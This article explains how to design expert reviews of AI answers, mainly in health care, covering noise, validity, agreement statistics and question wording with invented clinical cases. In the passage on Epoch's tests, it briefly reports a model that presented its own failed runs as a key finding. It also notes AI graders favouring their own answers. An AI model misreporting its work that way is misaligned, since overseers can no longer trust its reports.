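# Designing expert reviews of AI answers that professionals will complete

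## What professionals do when they judge AI answers

In an expert review of AI answers, people with professional training read a system's answers and record what they think of them. Researchers run such reviews to find out whether a system's answers are correct and safe, or which of two systems is better. The system is usually a large language model, a program like the one behind ChatGPT that has learned from huge amounts of text to write replies to questions. Most of the published reviews, and most of the evidence on how to run them, come from medicine.

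A *reviewer* is a professional who judges AI answers. The reviewer judges a *case*, which consists of one question, the AI answer or answers to it, and any background shown with them. A *judgment* is the reviewer's response to one question about one case.

### One case from start to finish

Dr Osei, an invented reviewer, is a family doctor who has agreed to judge twelve cases after evening clinic. The twelve are her *batch*, the set that the review's organiser asks her to finish in one sitting. In the first case, a man of 68 who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks if he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The AI answers in five fluent sentences that he should not take ibuprofen, because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, that paracetamol is the better choice, and that he should see a doctor if the knee swells. Every sentence is true, but the answer leaves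 out that paracetamol, taken daily for some time, can strengthen the effect of warfarin, which the man also ought to know.

The organiser has already made several choices that Dr Osei may not notice. The page hides the name of the AI system, which is called *blinding*, so her opinion of the company behind it can't affect her scores. The page shows one answer rather than two side by side. It includes no patient record, so she has to guess how well the man's kidneys work and what other tablets he takes, and another doctor may guess differently.

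Next she opens a link under the second sentence, which shows part of the warfarin leaflet. The leaflet is a *displayed source*, meaning a citation, document or patient record that the reviewer can see while judging. To save her time, the organiser has cut it down to the paragraph on ibuprofen. That paragraph supports the answer, so she is satisfied, but the warning about paracetamol was in a paragraph the organiser cut. A *reference answer*, one that experts wrote or approved, would probably have shown her the gap in seconds. It might also have led her to mark answers down just for differing from it.

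She then answers the four questions. Three are *Likert items*, statements that she rates from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). She gives the answer 5 for being factually correct, 4 for leaving out nothing the patient needs, and 5 for being easy for a patient to understand. The last question is whether the patient could come to harm by following the answer, and she ticks "no".

All four are *answer-level* ratings, since she judges the whole answer at once. In a *sentence-level* rating, she would have judged each of the five sentences separately. That takes longer and would not have helped here, because the problem was a missing sentence. A *rubric*, a written list of criteria, might have caught the omission with a line such as "warns about regular paracetamol", but someone would have had to write that line for this case beforehand.

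The reviewer moves on after three minutes, and nobody tells her about the missing paragraph. A week later, the organiser may include the same case in another batch without telling her, to see whether she judges it the same way. This is called a *hidden repeat*.

An organiser could ask many more than four questions. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 142 studies and groups what researchers asked about into 17 qualities, from accuracy and currency to empathy, bias and trust. Researchers used Likert items for most of these qualities, but for a few, such as currency and sound reasoning, they had reviewers mark only presence or absence. Asking about all 17 would increase the number of judgments Dr Osei makes in her evening from 48 to 204.

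### Three kinds of noise

Other doctors will score the same cases differently. Unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, whether between reviewers or within one reviewer over time, is called *noise*. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish three kinds, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives an example of each. In level noise, some judges hand down harsher sentences than others for bank robbery. In pattern noise, insurance underwriters price one particular policy differently. In occasion noise, a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

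The invented scores below show all three for a single Likert item, "the answer leaves out nothing the patient needs".

| Reviewer | Warfarin and ibuprofen | Child with a fever | Missed contraceptive pill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Osei | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Dr Brandt | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Dr Lin | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Dr Osei, a week later | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Dr Brandt is exactly one point stricter than Dr Osei on every case. This difference is called level noise. It has little effect on a comparison of two systems if each reviewer judges answers from both, because the strictness then affects both systems equally. But if Dr Brandt happens to receive most of one system's answers, it distorts the comparison a great deal, because that system is judged more strictly than the other.

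Dr Lin and Dr Osei give the same average score, yet they disagree on all three cases. This is pattern noise, which averages conceal. It may come from expertise rather than carelessness. If Dr Lin is a paediatrician, the 3 for the child with a fever may reflect something the other two reviewers missed, so an organiser who treats all disagreement as error will lose some of the experts' knowledge.

The last row shows occasion noise. Dr Osei's average has not changed, but two of her three scores have. Only repeat scoring reveals this. If each reviewer scores each case only once, you can't tell a score that reflects a bad evening from a settled difference of opinion, even with an agreement coefficient (a number for how far reviewers agree).

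It is hard to say how large occasion noise is when professionals judge AI answers, because the nearest figures come from other kinds of rating. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Jasberg and Sizov on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. In that work, 65% of users changed a rating when they rated the same item again after a short interval. Other recommender studies cited in the paper found that people rated very good and very bad items more consistently than middling ones. If the same is true of AI answers, occasion noise will be greatest for answers like the one on warfarin, which are mostly right.

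Professional judges' standards drift too. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight entries to a three-day AI safety event, seven of them in one long evening. A checking script showed that Schipper's standard had dropped by three quarters of a level as the judging went on. This is one person's account of judging reports submitted by people, but the working conditions were much like Dr Osei's. Sibony put the combined effect of the three kinds far higher for staff appraisals, telling McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's performance.

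### Validity, and why agreement does not secure it

Even if the organiser could remove all this noise, the scores might still be wrong. *Validity* is the degree to which a judgment measures what it is meant to measure. Dr Osei's 4 for completeness has low validity because she never saw the paragraph she needed.

Kahneman explains the relation with a formula in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. Bias is the average error, noise is the variability of the errors, and

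mean squared error = bias² + noise².

If the right score for the warfarin answer is 2, because the omission matters, then the three doctors' scores of 4, 3 and 5 have errors of 2, 1 and 3. The average error, or bias, is 2, and its square is 4. The errors differ from that average by 0, −1 and +1, so the squared noise is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The mean squared error is (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 4.67, which is the sum of the squared bias and the squared noise. If the doctors had discussed the answer and all settled on 4, their perfect agreement would have removed the noise, but the mean squared error would still have been 4. In a real review nobody knows the right score, so the organiser can measure the noise but not the bias.

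Good prose is one likely source of shared error. People tend to think that text is true when it is easy to read. Elangovan and colleagues connect this with the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of separate qualities. They argue that Likert items on factual correctness are especially vulnerable to this bias because they record how correct an answer seems. Nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used such items to measure correctness and completeness. Their argument rests on general psychology, with no experiment on physicians, but a panel of doctors could plausibly agree closely that a wrong answer is right because it is well written.

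People can also prefer a tool that is less useful to them. Elangovan and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people preferred a two-level computer menu, although they worked faster and made fewer mistakes with a one-level menu. A physician's approval of an AI answer may be an equally poor indicator of whether the answer helps anyone.

*Attrition* is the loss of reviewers who agreed to take part but never began or stopped before the end. An organiser who worries about it will want an easy form. Suppose the organiser replaces Dr Osei's four questions with one: is this a good answer, thumbs up or thumbs down? She and nearly all her colleagues finish twelve cases in a quarter of an hour, so attrition is low. Noise also looks low, because reviewers with only two options mostly agree. But the organiser has learned only that doctors like how the answers read.

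If the form instead required her to check every claim against the full leaflet and list what is missing, she would find the paracetamol warning. She would also spend fifteen minutes on the case, and she would quit for good after the fourth case. Her four sets of judgments would still be useful, but eight cases would lose a reviewer, and the doctors with time to finish might judge differently from the busier ones. Much of the work of designing a review is finding a form between these two.

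### What researchers in health care do now

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) gives the fullest picture of current practice. It is a scoping review, which maps how a field works without grading the quality of each study. It covers 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people judged AI answers on health. The answers were for clinical work, such as diagnosis and treatment decisions, in 26 of the studies and for patients and the public in the other 45.

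Most panels were small. Across both groups, 47 of the 71 studies had five reviewers or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. With so few reviewers, replacing one can change the result. In the scores above, Dr Osei and Dr Lin give an average of 4, but Dr Osei and Dr Brandt give an average of 3.5 for the same answers. Most panels also drew their reviewers from a single medical specialty, which may lead them to agree more closely and consider a narrower range of issues.

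Researchers most often used five-point Likert items (24 studies) or a rubric they had written themselves (23 studies). In only two studies did they rely chiefly on a validated instrument, meaning a questionnaire that others had already tested. Another 14 studies combined methods, so these counts understate how often each one appeared. A rubric written for one study can fit the task closely, but its scores are hard to compare with those from other studies. Yang and colleagues also found that researchers used the same words to mean different things. "Usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others. In five studies, researchers did not define the qualities they asked about.

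Accuracy in some form appeared in 56 studies. Potential for harm appeared in 12, including only two of the 26 clinical studies, which is surprisingly few given that one bad clinical answer can injure someone.

Some studies also asked the wrong people. Clinicians rated how empathetic an answer was or whether patients would understand it, as Dr Osei did when she gave her 5 for ease of understanding. They were guessing at something patients could have told the researchers directly. The limitation that researchers reported most often in their own studies was that the judgments were subjective, and some wrote that reviewers interpreted the same criterion differently or struggled to tell adjacent points on a scale apart. Nearly all the studies tested versions of ChatGPT that are now old. The review is still a good guide to how people set up the judging, but the fact that a practice is common is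 no evidence that it works.

### Why experts still do the judging

Models can also grade answers, far more cheaply than people can. RAND researchers have tested five ways of building such graders because human grading of open-ended work is so expensive. In 2024, Tam and colleagues expected human judgment to remain the standard for the near future, partly because they distrusted models as graders. More recent evidence is now needed to support that argument.

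Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has been testing whether models can do its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models each got one attempt at 11 tasks, without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. One of the two, GPT-6 Astra, set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding, a mistake that only someone who knows the work would recognize.

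Epoch followed up in November with newer models, again grading by hand. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. Models that grade have a weakness of their own, self-preference, which is a tendency to favour answers they wrote. It is hard to measure because a model that picks its own answer may have written the best one. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a comparison of 20 models by Jinming Yang and other researchers, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

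Strong evidence also favors AI reviews over expert ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews of journal articles better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite a comparison at a cardiology journal, where reviews by three AI systems scored higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria. Two editors judged those reviews without knowing which ones AI had written, so this evidence for AI reviews itself depends on blinded expert judgment.

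The experts' share of the work shrinks as models improve. Epoch has dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because one model now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Hong and colleagues found that models still did worst on open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Those tasks are also the hardest to turn into a form with four questions.

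## Measuring how far reviewers agree

When several reviewers have judged the same cases, the organiser can measure how far they agreed, but the result depends heavily on the formula. For one large set of physician judgments, three common formulas give 78%, 0.38 and 0.56.

Those judgments come from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 for testing AI models. For each judgment, a physician read a model's answer and marked one rubric criterion, such as referring an emergency to urgent care, as "met" or "not met". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments. Below, an *item* means one answer paired with one criterion.

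### Raw agreement and kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of pairs of reviewers who gave an item the same label. If n reviewers judged an item and m of them marked it "met", the share of pairs who disagree is

2m(n − m) / n(n − 1).

When two of three physicians mark "met", two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the disagreement rate is 2/3. The average rate over all HealthBench items is 22%, so raw agreement is 78%.

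Luck alone would produce much of that. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. Two people who ticked "met" that often without reading anything would both tick it on 0.77² = 59.3% of items and both tick "not met" on 0.23² = 5.3%, so they would agree on 64.6%. *Kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the reviewers covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

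For HealthBench this is (0.78 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.38. The calculation estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, as Fleiss's kappa does. This suits a review where different reviewers judge different cases. Cohen's kappa is meant for two reviewers who judged all the same cases, and it estimates chance agreement from each reviewer's share of "met" labels.

*Randolph's kappa* uses the same formula but assumes that chance picks every label equally often. With two labels, chance agreement is 1/2, and the HealthBench figure becomes (0.78 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.56. It is suitable when reviewers may use each label as often as they like and the organiser doesn't want a lopsided mix of labels to lower the coefficient. Its weakness is that it depends on how many labels the form offers. If HealthBench had offered a third label, "unsure", that nobody chose, the same judgments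 would have given a Randolph's kappa of 0.67.

### When one label is rare

Agreement coefficients can differ widely when one label is much more common than the others. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark AI answers to 200 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect, with the option to abstain. On average, pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers. Raw agreement and kappa differed most where few answers were correct.

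The same rate of agreement can produce a different kappa for each model, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Across the whole study, the weakest of the five models that answered the questions got 17.8% right and the best got 66.0%. If physicians agreed on 84% of the answers from each model, kappa would be about 0.64 for the best model but only 0.45 for the weakest, because two physicians who each mark more than 80% of answers "incorrect" will often agree by chance.

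A more extreme example comes from outside medicine. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied how often the phrase "rather than" annoys readers of research papers. Two of them, both language researchers, labelled the same sentences without knowing which papers they came from. Of 989 readable sentences, one found 91 annoying and the other found 66, but only 19 sentences annoyed both.

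| What the reviewers judged | Raw agreement | Kappa | Randolph's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench items, met or not met | 78% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| German medical answers, correct or incorrect | 84% | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Sentences in papers, annoying or not | 88% | 0.18 | 0.76 |

The two language researchers have the highest raw agreement in the table and the lowest kappa. They agreed on 88% of sentences, mainly because 851 sentences annoyed neither of them. Of the 138 sentences that annoyed at least one of them, 14% annoyed both. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive than kappa to rare labels, was 0.86.

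The right choice depends on what the organiser will do with the labels. If the rare label is "could harm the patient", an organiser who wants a list of dangerous answers should take the 0.18 seriously, because two reviewers would produce mostly different lists. The low figure matters less to an organiser who only wants to know roughly how many answers are dangerous, because two reviewers can flag different answers and still flag a similar number. In either case, reporting how many times each label appeared lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

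### Agreement on a scale

On a five-point Likert item, scores of 4 and 5 differ much less than scores of 1 and 5, but ordinary kappa treats both pairs as equal mismatches. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for scores that are close. In its usual form, two scores d points apart on a k-point scale get a credit of 1 − d²/(k − 1)², so on a five-point scale neighbouring scores get 0.94 and scores at opposite ends get 0.

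The *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC, handles any number of reviewers. It splits the variance of the scores into parts and asks how much of it comes from the cases:

ICC = case variance / (case variance + reviewer variance + residual variance).

Case variance reflects how much cases differ in ways that reviewers agree on. Reviewer variance reflects differences in how strict reviewers are overall, and the residual is the remaining variance.

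In the previous section's invented example, Dr Osei scored the three cases 4, 5 and 3, and Dr Brandt scored them 3, 4 and 2. They never gave a case the same score, so their raw agreement is zero. But Dr Brandt was always one point stricter, so the case variance is 1, the reviewer variance is 0.5 and the residual is 0, which gives an ICC of 0.67. If the organiser only wants to rank the answers, this difference in strictness doesn't matter, and leaving out the reviewer variance gives an ICC of 1. The first version of the ICC measures *absolute agreement* and the second measures *consistency*. A paper that reports "the ICC" should state which version it used.

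Adding Dr Lin's scores of 5, 3 and 4 lowers both versions to 0. Three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but one reviewer with a different view can change the result that much in a small panel.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, used the absolute version of the ICC. After a 90-minute joint practice session, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems, scoring eight qualities from 1 to 5. The ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.269 overall, so only about 27% of the variance in scores came from differences between answers that the psychiatrists agreed on. For individual qualities, the ICC ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clearly the answer set out the limits of an AI) to 0.295 for active listening.

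The ICC can be low even when reviewers' scores are close, because it also falls when the answers are all about equally good and case variance is therefore small. An organiser should expect a lower ICC from the same reviewers when testing two excellent systems than when testing an excellent system against a poor one.

### How many reviewers each case needs

Averaging several reviewers' judgments cancels some of their differences. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the gain. If one reviewer's reliability is R, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is

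kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

Reliability here means the expected correlation between this panel's averages and those of another panel of the same size and kind. When reviewers choose between two labels, the pooled kappa nearly equals an ICC, so the HealthBench figure of 0.38 can be used directly in the formula.

| Physicians per item | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.65 |
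| 5 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.81 |

The second and third physicians together raise the coefficient by 0.27, but the fourth and fifth raise it by only 0.10. By widely used thresholds, which Jafari and colleagues also apply, 0.38 is "poor", 0.65 is "good" and 0.75 is "excellent". The physicians are no better at judging in the last row than in the first, so anyone reporting a coefficient has to say whether it describes one reviewer or the average of several.

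For the three psychiatrists, the Spearman-Brown formula converts an ICC of 0.269 for a single rater into 0.525 for their average, which matches the figure the researchers report. This match doesn't test the formula, because the ICC for an average is the same formula in another form. Raising the ICC for the average to 0.80 would take eleven psychiatrists.

Even eleven reviewers might not help much, because the formula works only if disagreements cancel out. On boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and a stricter colleague gave 163 of them a 2. The stricter psychiatrist explained in an interview that an answer earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. The average of 3 matches neither opinion. More psychiatrists would make the average steadier, but they wouldn't settle whether an answer needs such a reminder. The organiser has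 to either decide that and write it into the rubric or report the two opinions separately.

The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle missing judgments. For boundaries it was −0.203, which means more disagreement than chance would produce. They interpreted this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. That is unlikely, because the ICC for the same scores is slightly above zero. A constant gap between a strict and a lenient reviewer is enough to make alpha negative.

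### What divides the HealthBench physicians

An agreement coefficient doesn't explain why reviewers disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the reasons in the HealthBench data, in which 186 physicians judged 29,511 items using 34 criteria. They fitted a model to estimate how much the labels varied with the physician and with the criterion. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained.

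The 2.4% is good news for organisers who worry that some reviewers are stricter than others. Seven physicians stood out from the rest, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion mattered much more for whether an answer passed than for whether physicians disagreed about it. It explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method.

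They read the residual as pattern noise and occasion noise combined. That overstates the noise, because the model has no term for the item. Suppose all the physicians agreed perfectly, and half the answers met a certain criterion. A model with terms only for the physician and the criterion couldn't explain which answers passed, so all of that variation would go into the residual, although there would be no noise.

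The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. For labels with two values, the variance between reviewers of the same item is half the share of pairs who disagree, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.177. Disagreement therefore makes up about 62% of the variance, and the other 38% comes from differences between items that physicians agree on. The criterion accounts for 15.8 of those 38 points. The remaining 22 or so must be in the residual, so roughly a quarter of the supposed noise is physicians agreeing that some answers are better than others.

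The main finding still holds after this correction, since about 60% of the variance is disagreement that a physician's general strictness does not explain. But the correction affects one comparison in the paper. The researchers contrast their 2.4% with an ICC of 0.43 that another team found for clinicians using Likert items, and suggest that labels with only two values may hide some of the structure. The 2.4% is the share of variance due to reviewers, while 0.43 is the share due to cases. The comparable HealthBench figure is 0.38, which is close to 0.43.

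Physicians disagreed most about borderline answers. Where fewer than half the labels were "met", they disagreed on 38.5% of items, compared with 1.9% where nearly all were. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the researchers used the same labels to measure both quality and disagreement. When they left out the item in question and estimated quality from the rest, the pattern remained but explained only 3% of the variance.

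The most useful result for an organiser is that reviewers disagreed more often when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording. A separate group of physicians had sorted some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Reviewers disagreed on 28.0% of items where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The odds of disagreement (the chance of a split divided by the chance of no split) were 2.55 times as high in the first group. Where the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, reviewers disagreed on 13.4% of items, practically the same as with no uncertainty.

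So physicians seem able to agree on how an AI should answer when there is no settled medical view, but they have trouble when they must guess at the patient's situation, as Dr Osei had to guess about the man's kidneys. However, nobody added the missing context to see if disagreement fell. The conversations with gaps may also have come with harder criteria, since physicians disagreed on 30% of the items about whether an answer sought the context it needed, more than for any other group of criteria. The type of uncertainty also explained only 3.4% of the variance. Still, filling in missing context takes the organiser little effort, and the researchers found nothing else an organiser could change with as much effect. Medical specialty made little difference. Criteria that called for a value judgment produced slightly more disagreement, and neither the length of an answer nor a computer analysis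 of its meaning predicted disagreement well.

### Hidden repeats

No HealthBench physician graded the same item twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement between physicians comes from individuals grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect it could be a lot. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

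A hidden repeat directly measures how consistently a reviewer judges the same case. The organiser repeats an early case under a new number among the reviewer's later cases and counts only one of the two judgments in the results.

In a study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, two readers of research papers each labelled 80 sentences a second time as annoying, legitimate or unsure. One gave the same label to 61 of the sentences (76%) and the other to 67 (84%). With 80 repeats, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly nine points.

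Apart from sampling error, two reviewers can't agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves on average. The two readers agreed with themselves 80% of the time on average and with each other 74% of the time. Most of their disagreement over the three labels could therefore come from readers changing their own answers, largely between "legitimate" and "unsure". For "annoying" alone, they changed their answers on about 6% of repeats but differed from each other on 12% of sentences, so at least half of that disagreement reflects a real difference in taste.

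Physicians judging AI answers may be more or less consistent than this. To find out, an organiser has to repeat some cases in the review itself, and a batch of twelve cases has room for only one or two repeats. Ten reviewers with two repeats each provide 20 comparisons, enough to notice serious inconsistency but not to measure it precisely. Reviewers who recognise a case may repeat their earlier judgment from memory, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A gap of several days reduces that risk, but some reviewers will have quit by then.

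### Raising the number without better judgments

Researchers can also raise agreement after the reviewers have finished. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to do this. The study examined whether AI replies in counselling conversations encourage people to think for themselves or do the thinking for them. Seven graduate students in clinical psychology scored user messages and AI replies on 20 attributes, and the researchers compared the students' scores with a standard that three senior experts had agreed on.

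For six of the attributes, all scored from 0 to 2, the researchers treated one pair of neighbouring scores as the same, such as 1 and 2 on empathy. This raised average agreement between pairs of students from 69.3% to 75.6%. Those six attributes made up only 22 of the 80 scores for each user message and its five replies, so agreement on them must have risen by about 23 points.

Merging points on a rating scale can never lower raw agreement, because ratings that matched before still match, and it makes chance matches more likely. Two reviewers who choose at random among three points agree a third of the time. If two of those points count as one, they agree five-ninths of the time.

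Merging points on the scale is reasonable if the difference between them doesn't affect the conclusions. Here it did, because the researchers built their risk scores from the full 0-to-2 scale, even for the attributes whose points they had merged to measure agreement. The 75.6% therefore describes coarser scores than the ones they used to compare AI models. To their credit, they also report the lower figure.

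The researchers also dropped one student, who agreed least with the experts and was the only one whose agreement fell after a training workshop. In the second round of scoring, the seven students matched the expert standard 77.4% of the time on average. The researchers report the average without the dropped student, which was 78.8%. The difference is small, but it comes from selecting reviewers by their agreement and then reporting that agreement. In a panel of three, the effect could be much larger. Dropping the strictest psychiatrist from the mental health study would almost certainly have raised its agreement, but it would also have removed the only expert who thought nearly every answer lacked an important warning.

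An organiser can still remove a reviewer for cause, for example someone who gave every case the same score in ten seconds. The organiser should write down the rule for removal before the review starts and base it on something other than disagreement. If the rule removes someone, the report should give the agreement with and without that person.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Reviewers can agree perfectly on a wrong score, as the warfarin example showed. Suppose that nine doctors in ten would not notice that the paracetamol warning was missing and would mark the answer complete. Two doctors chosen at random would then agree 82% of the time. Adding doctors to the panel would make its majority verdict more reliable but also more often wrong. A single doctor would notice the omission 10% of the time, a majority of three less than 3% of the time, and a majority of five less than 1%.

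Reviewers can also agree because of something they were all shown. The physicians in the German study saw a reference answer beside each AI answer, which probably helped them agree on what was correct. They had no such guide to how difficult each question was, and they hardly agreed on difficulty at all (alpha 0.208). Difficulty is also more a matter of opinion, so the reference answer may not explain the whole gap. But if a reference answer had been wrong, most of the ten physicians could have repeated the error, and their kappa would have been just as high.

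To find out whether reviewers are right, the organiser needs to include a few cases where the correct judgment is beyond dispute, such as an answer with a planted tenfold dosing error, and count how many reviewers judge each one correctly.

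## Writing the questions reviewers answer

Suppose a mother asks an AI system what to do for her two-year-old, who has a temperature of 39°C. The system answers that a fever usually means the body is fighting an infection. It recommends children's paracetamol at the dose on the label, adds that the medicine takes two hours to start working, and suggests offering drinks often.

This invented answer has three faults. Paracetamol starts to work in about half an hour. The answer doesn't mention ibuprofen, which the mother could use instead. It also leaves out the signs that a feverish child needs urgent care, such as a rash that doesn't fade under pressure or unusual drowsiness.

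The review form has a single Likert item: "The answer is complete, correct and safe." Dr Osei gives the answer 2 because the warning signs are missing. Dr Lin gives it 3 because of the two hours. Dr Brandt finds no advice that would hurt the child and gives it 4. The three doctors may agree about every fault, but each has answered a different question. An organiser who sees only the scores will mistake the differences between them for noise.

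| Fault | Correct? | Complete? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time for paracetamol to start working | No | Yes | Yes |
| No mention of ibuprofen | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| No warning signs | Yes | No | No |

Three separate questions would be better, but they would still overlap. In the last row, the missing warning signs make the answer both incomplete and unsafe, so one fault would lower two scores.

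### Choosing the qualities and separating them

The organiser should start with the decision that depends on the results. Someone deciding whether patients may use a system needs to know about harm, while someone choosing between two equally safe systems may care more about clarity. User complaints can also suggest questions. *From Feedback to Checklists* turned feedback from users of an AI note-taking system into a checklist. The checklist predicted human ratings better than a baseline approach did on data from more than 21,000 clinical encounters.

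Organisers can also borrow a general set of questions. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) describes a set built for AI output on health. The first draft had six broad headings, one of which was "completeness and safety". A panel of 23 experts split the six into ten narrower qualities. Reviewers rate each quality on a four-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or choose "not applicable".

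Fifteen clinicians tried OMNI on 200 AI outputs and 50 Reddit replies by physicians, covering four tasks that ranged from answering patients' questions to writing letters between doctors. Depending on the task, pairs of clinicians chose the same option for 31% to 53% of ratings. When the researchers counted only the direction of each rating, agreement rose to between 59% and 80%, partly because merging options makes matches more likely. Ratings with OMNI differed between AI models, but the pilot had no comparison group using the six broad headings, so it can't show whether splitting them improved the ratings.

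Some overlap also remained after the split. OMNI defines safety to include critical actions and appropriate follow-up, and completeness to include necessary actions and follow-up. The missing warning signs would therefore lower both scores. Cornelisse and colleagues accept some overlap because the qualities of good care are related. That is reasonable if an organiser reports each score separately, but adding the scores would count the same fault twice.

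Answering ten questions is also a lot of work. Each of the four doctors who judged the Reddit questions made 1,500 ratings. For the letters between doctors, oncologists chose "not applicable" for more than half of their ratings on references and on coerciveness, so the organiser could have dropped both questions from that task. Nine of the 15 clinicians said some projects could do without certain qualities. The researchers didn't measure how long the work took. All 15 clinicians were investigators on the study, so their willingness to finish is weak evidence of how many outside reviewers would.

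### Defining each quality

A definition should settle the cases reviewers are likely to argue about. It helps to include one example that just fails and one that just passes. For the fever answer, the organiser could write: "An answer is incomplete if it leaves out something that could change what the parent needs to do tonight. Leaving out the warning signs makes it incomplete, but leaving out ibuprofen does not." An obviously terrible answer is a less useful example because reviewers would fail it anyway.

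Reviewers also need to know how to combine several faults. One reviewer might let four good points outweigh a bad one, while another fails the answer for the bad point alone. In OMNI, reviewers start at "strongly disagree" and move up only while the answer meets the criteria for the next step, so the most serious fault determines the rating.

With those decisions made, the organiser can replace "The answer is complete, correct and safe" with three questions:

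1. Is any statement in the answer medically wrong? (No / Yes, but it would not change what the parent does / Yes, and it could)
2. Does the answer leave out anything that could change what the parent needs to do tonight? (No / Yes)
3. How likely is it that following the advice given would injure the child? (Not at all / Slightly / Moderately / Very)

The third question covers only the advice in the answer, so the missing warning signs count only once, under the second question. Readers of the results must remember that an answer can do well on the third question and still be dangerous because of what it omits. The new form also triples the number of judgments, from 12 to 36 for a batch of 12 cases.

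### Whole answers or single sentences

The organiser also has to choose between answer-level and sentence-level rating for each question. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two with six physician reviewers and 300 answers. The answers were to 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app, and each question had one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. The reviewers were hired through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and paid $25 an hour. Each reviewer judged 150 answers, and three reviewers judged each answer.

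The reviewers rated their answers both ways, in alternating blocks so that neither method always came first. For sentence-level rating, they saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted, and they judged up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. Both forms used five-point Likert items on three qualities. Correctness meant agreement with current medical knowledge, relevance meant addressing the patient's question, and "communicates risks" meant telling the patient about risks and reasons to avoid a treatment.

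Before measuring agreement, the researchers merged the five steps into three. They also tried combining the sentence ratings into a pass or fail for the whole answer. An answer failed on correctness if any sentence was incorrect, and passed on relevance or risks if any sentence was good. The table gives Randolph's kappa.

| Quality | Whole answer | By sentence | Sentences combined into pass or fail |
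|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Correctness probably did better when rated by sentence because reviewers can check many medical claims one at a time. Relevance depends more on the surrounding text. One patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby. The physician's answer says in one sentence that the drug treats severe acne. That sentence's relevance is hard to judge because it helps explain what the drug is but answers neither half of the question. The researchers' definition of relevance may have made the problem worse, since it included addressing all the patient's concerns, which a single sentence can rarely do.

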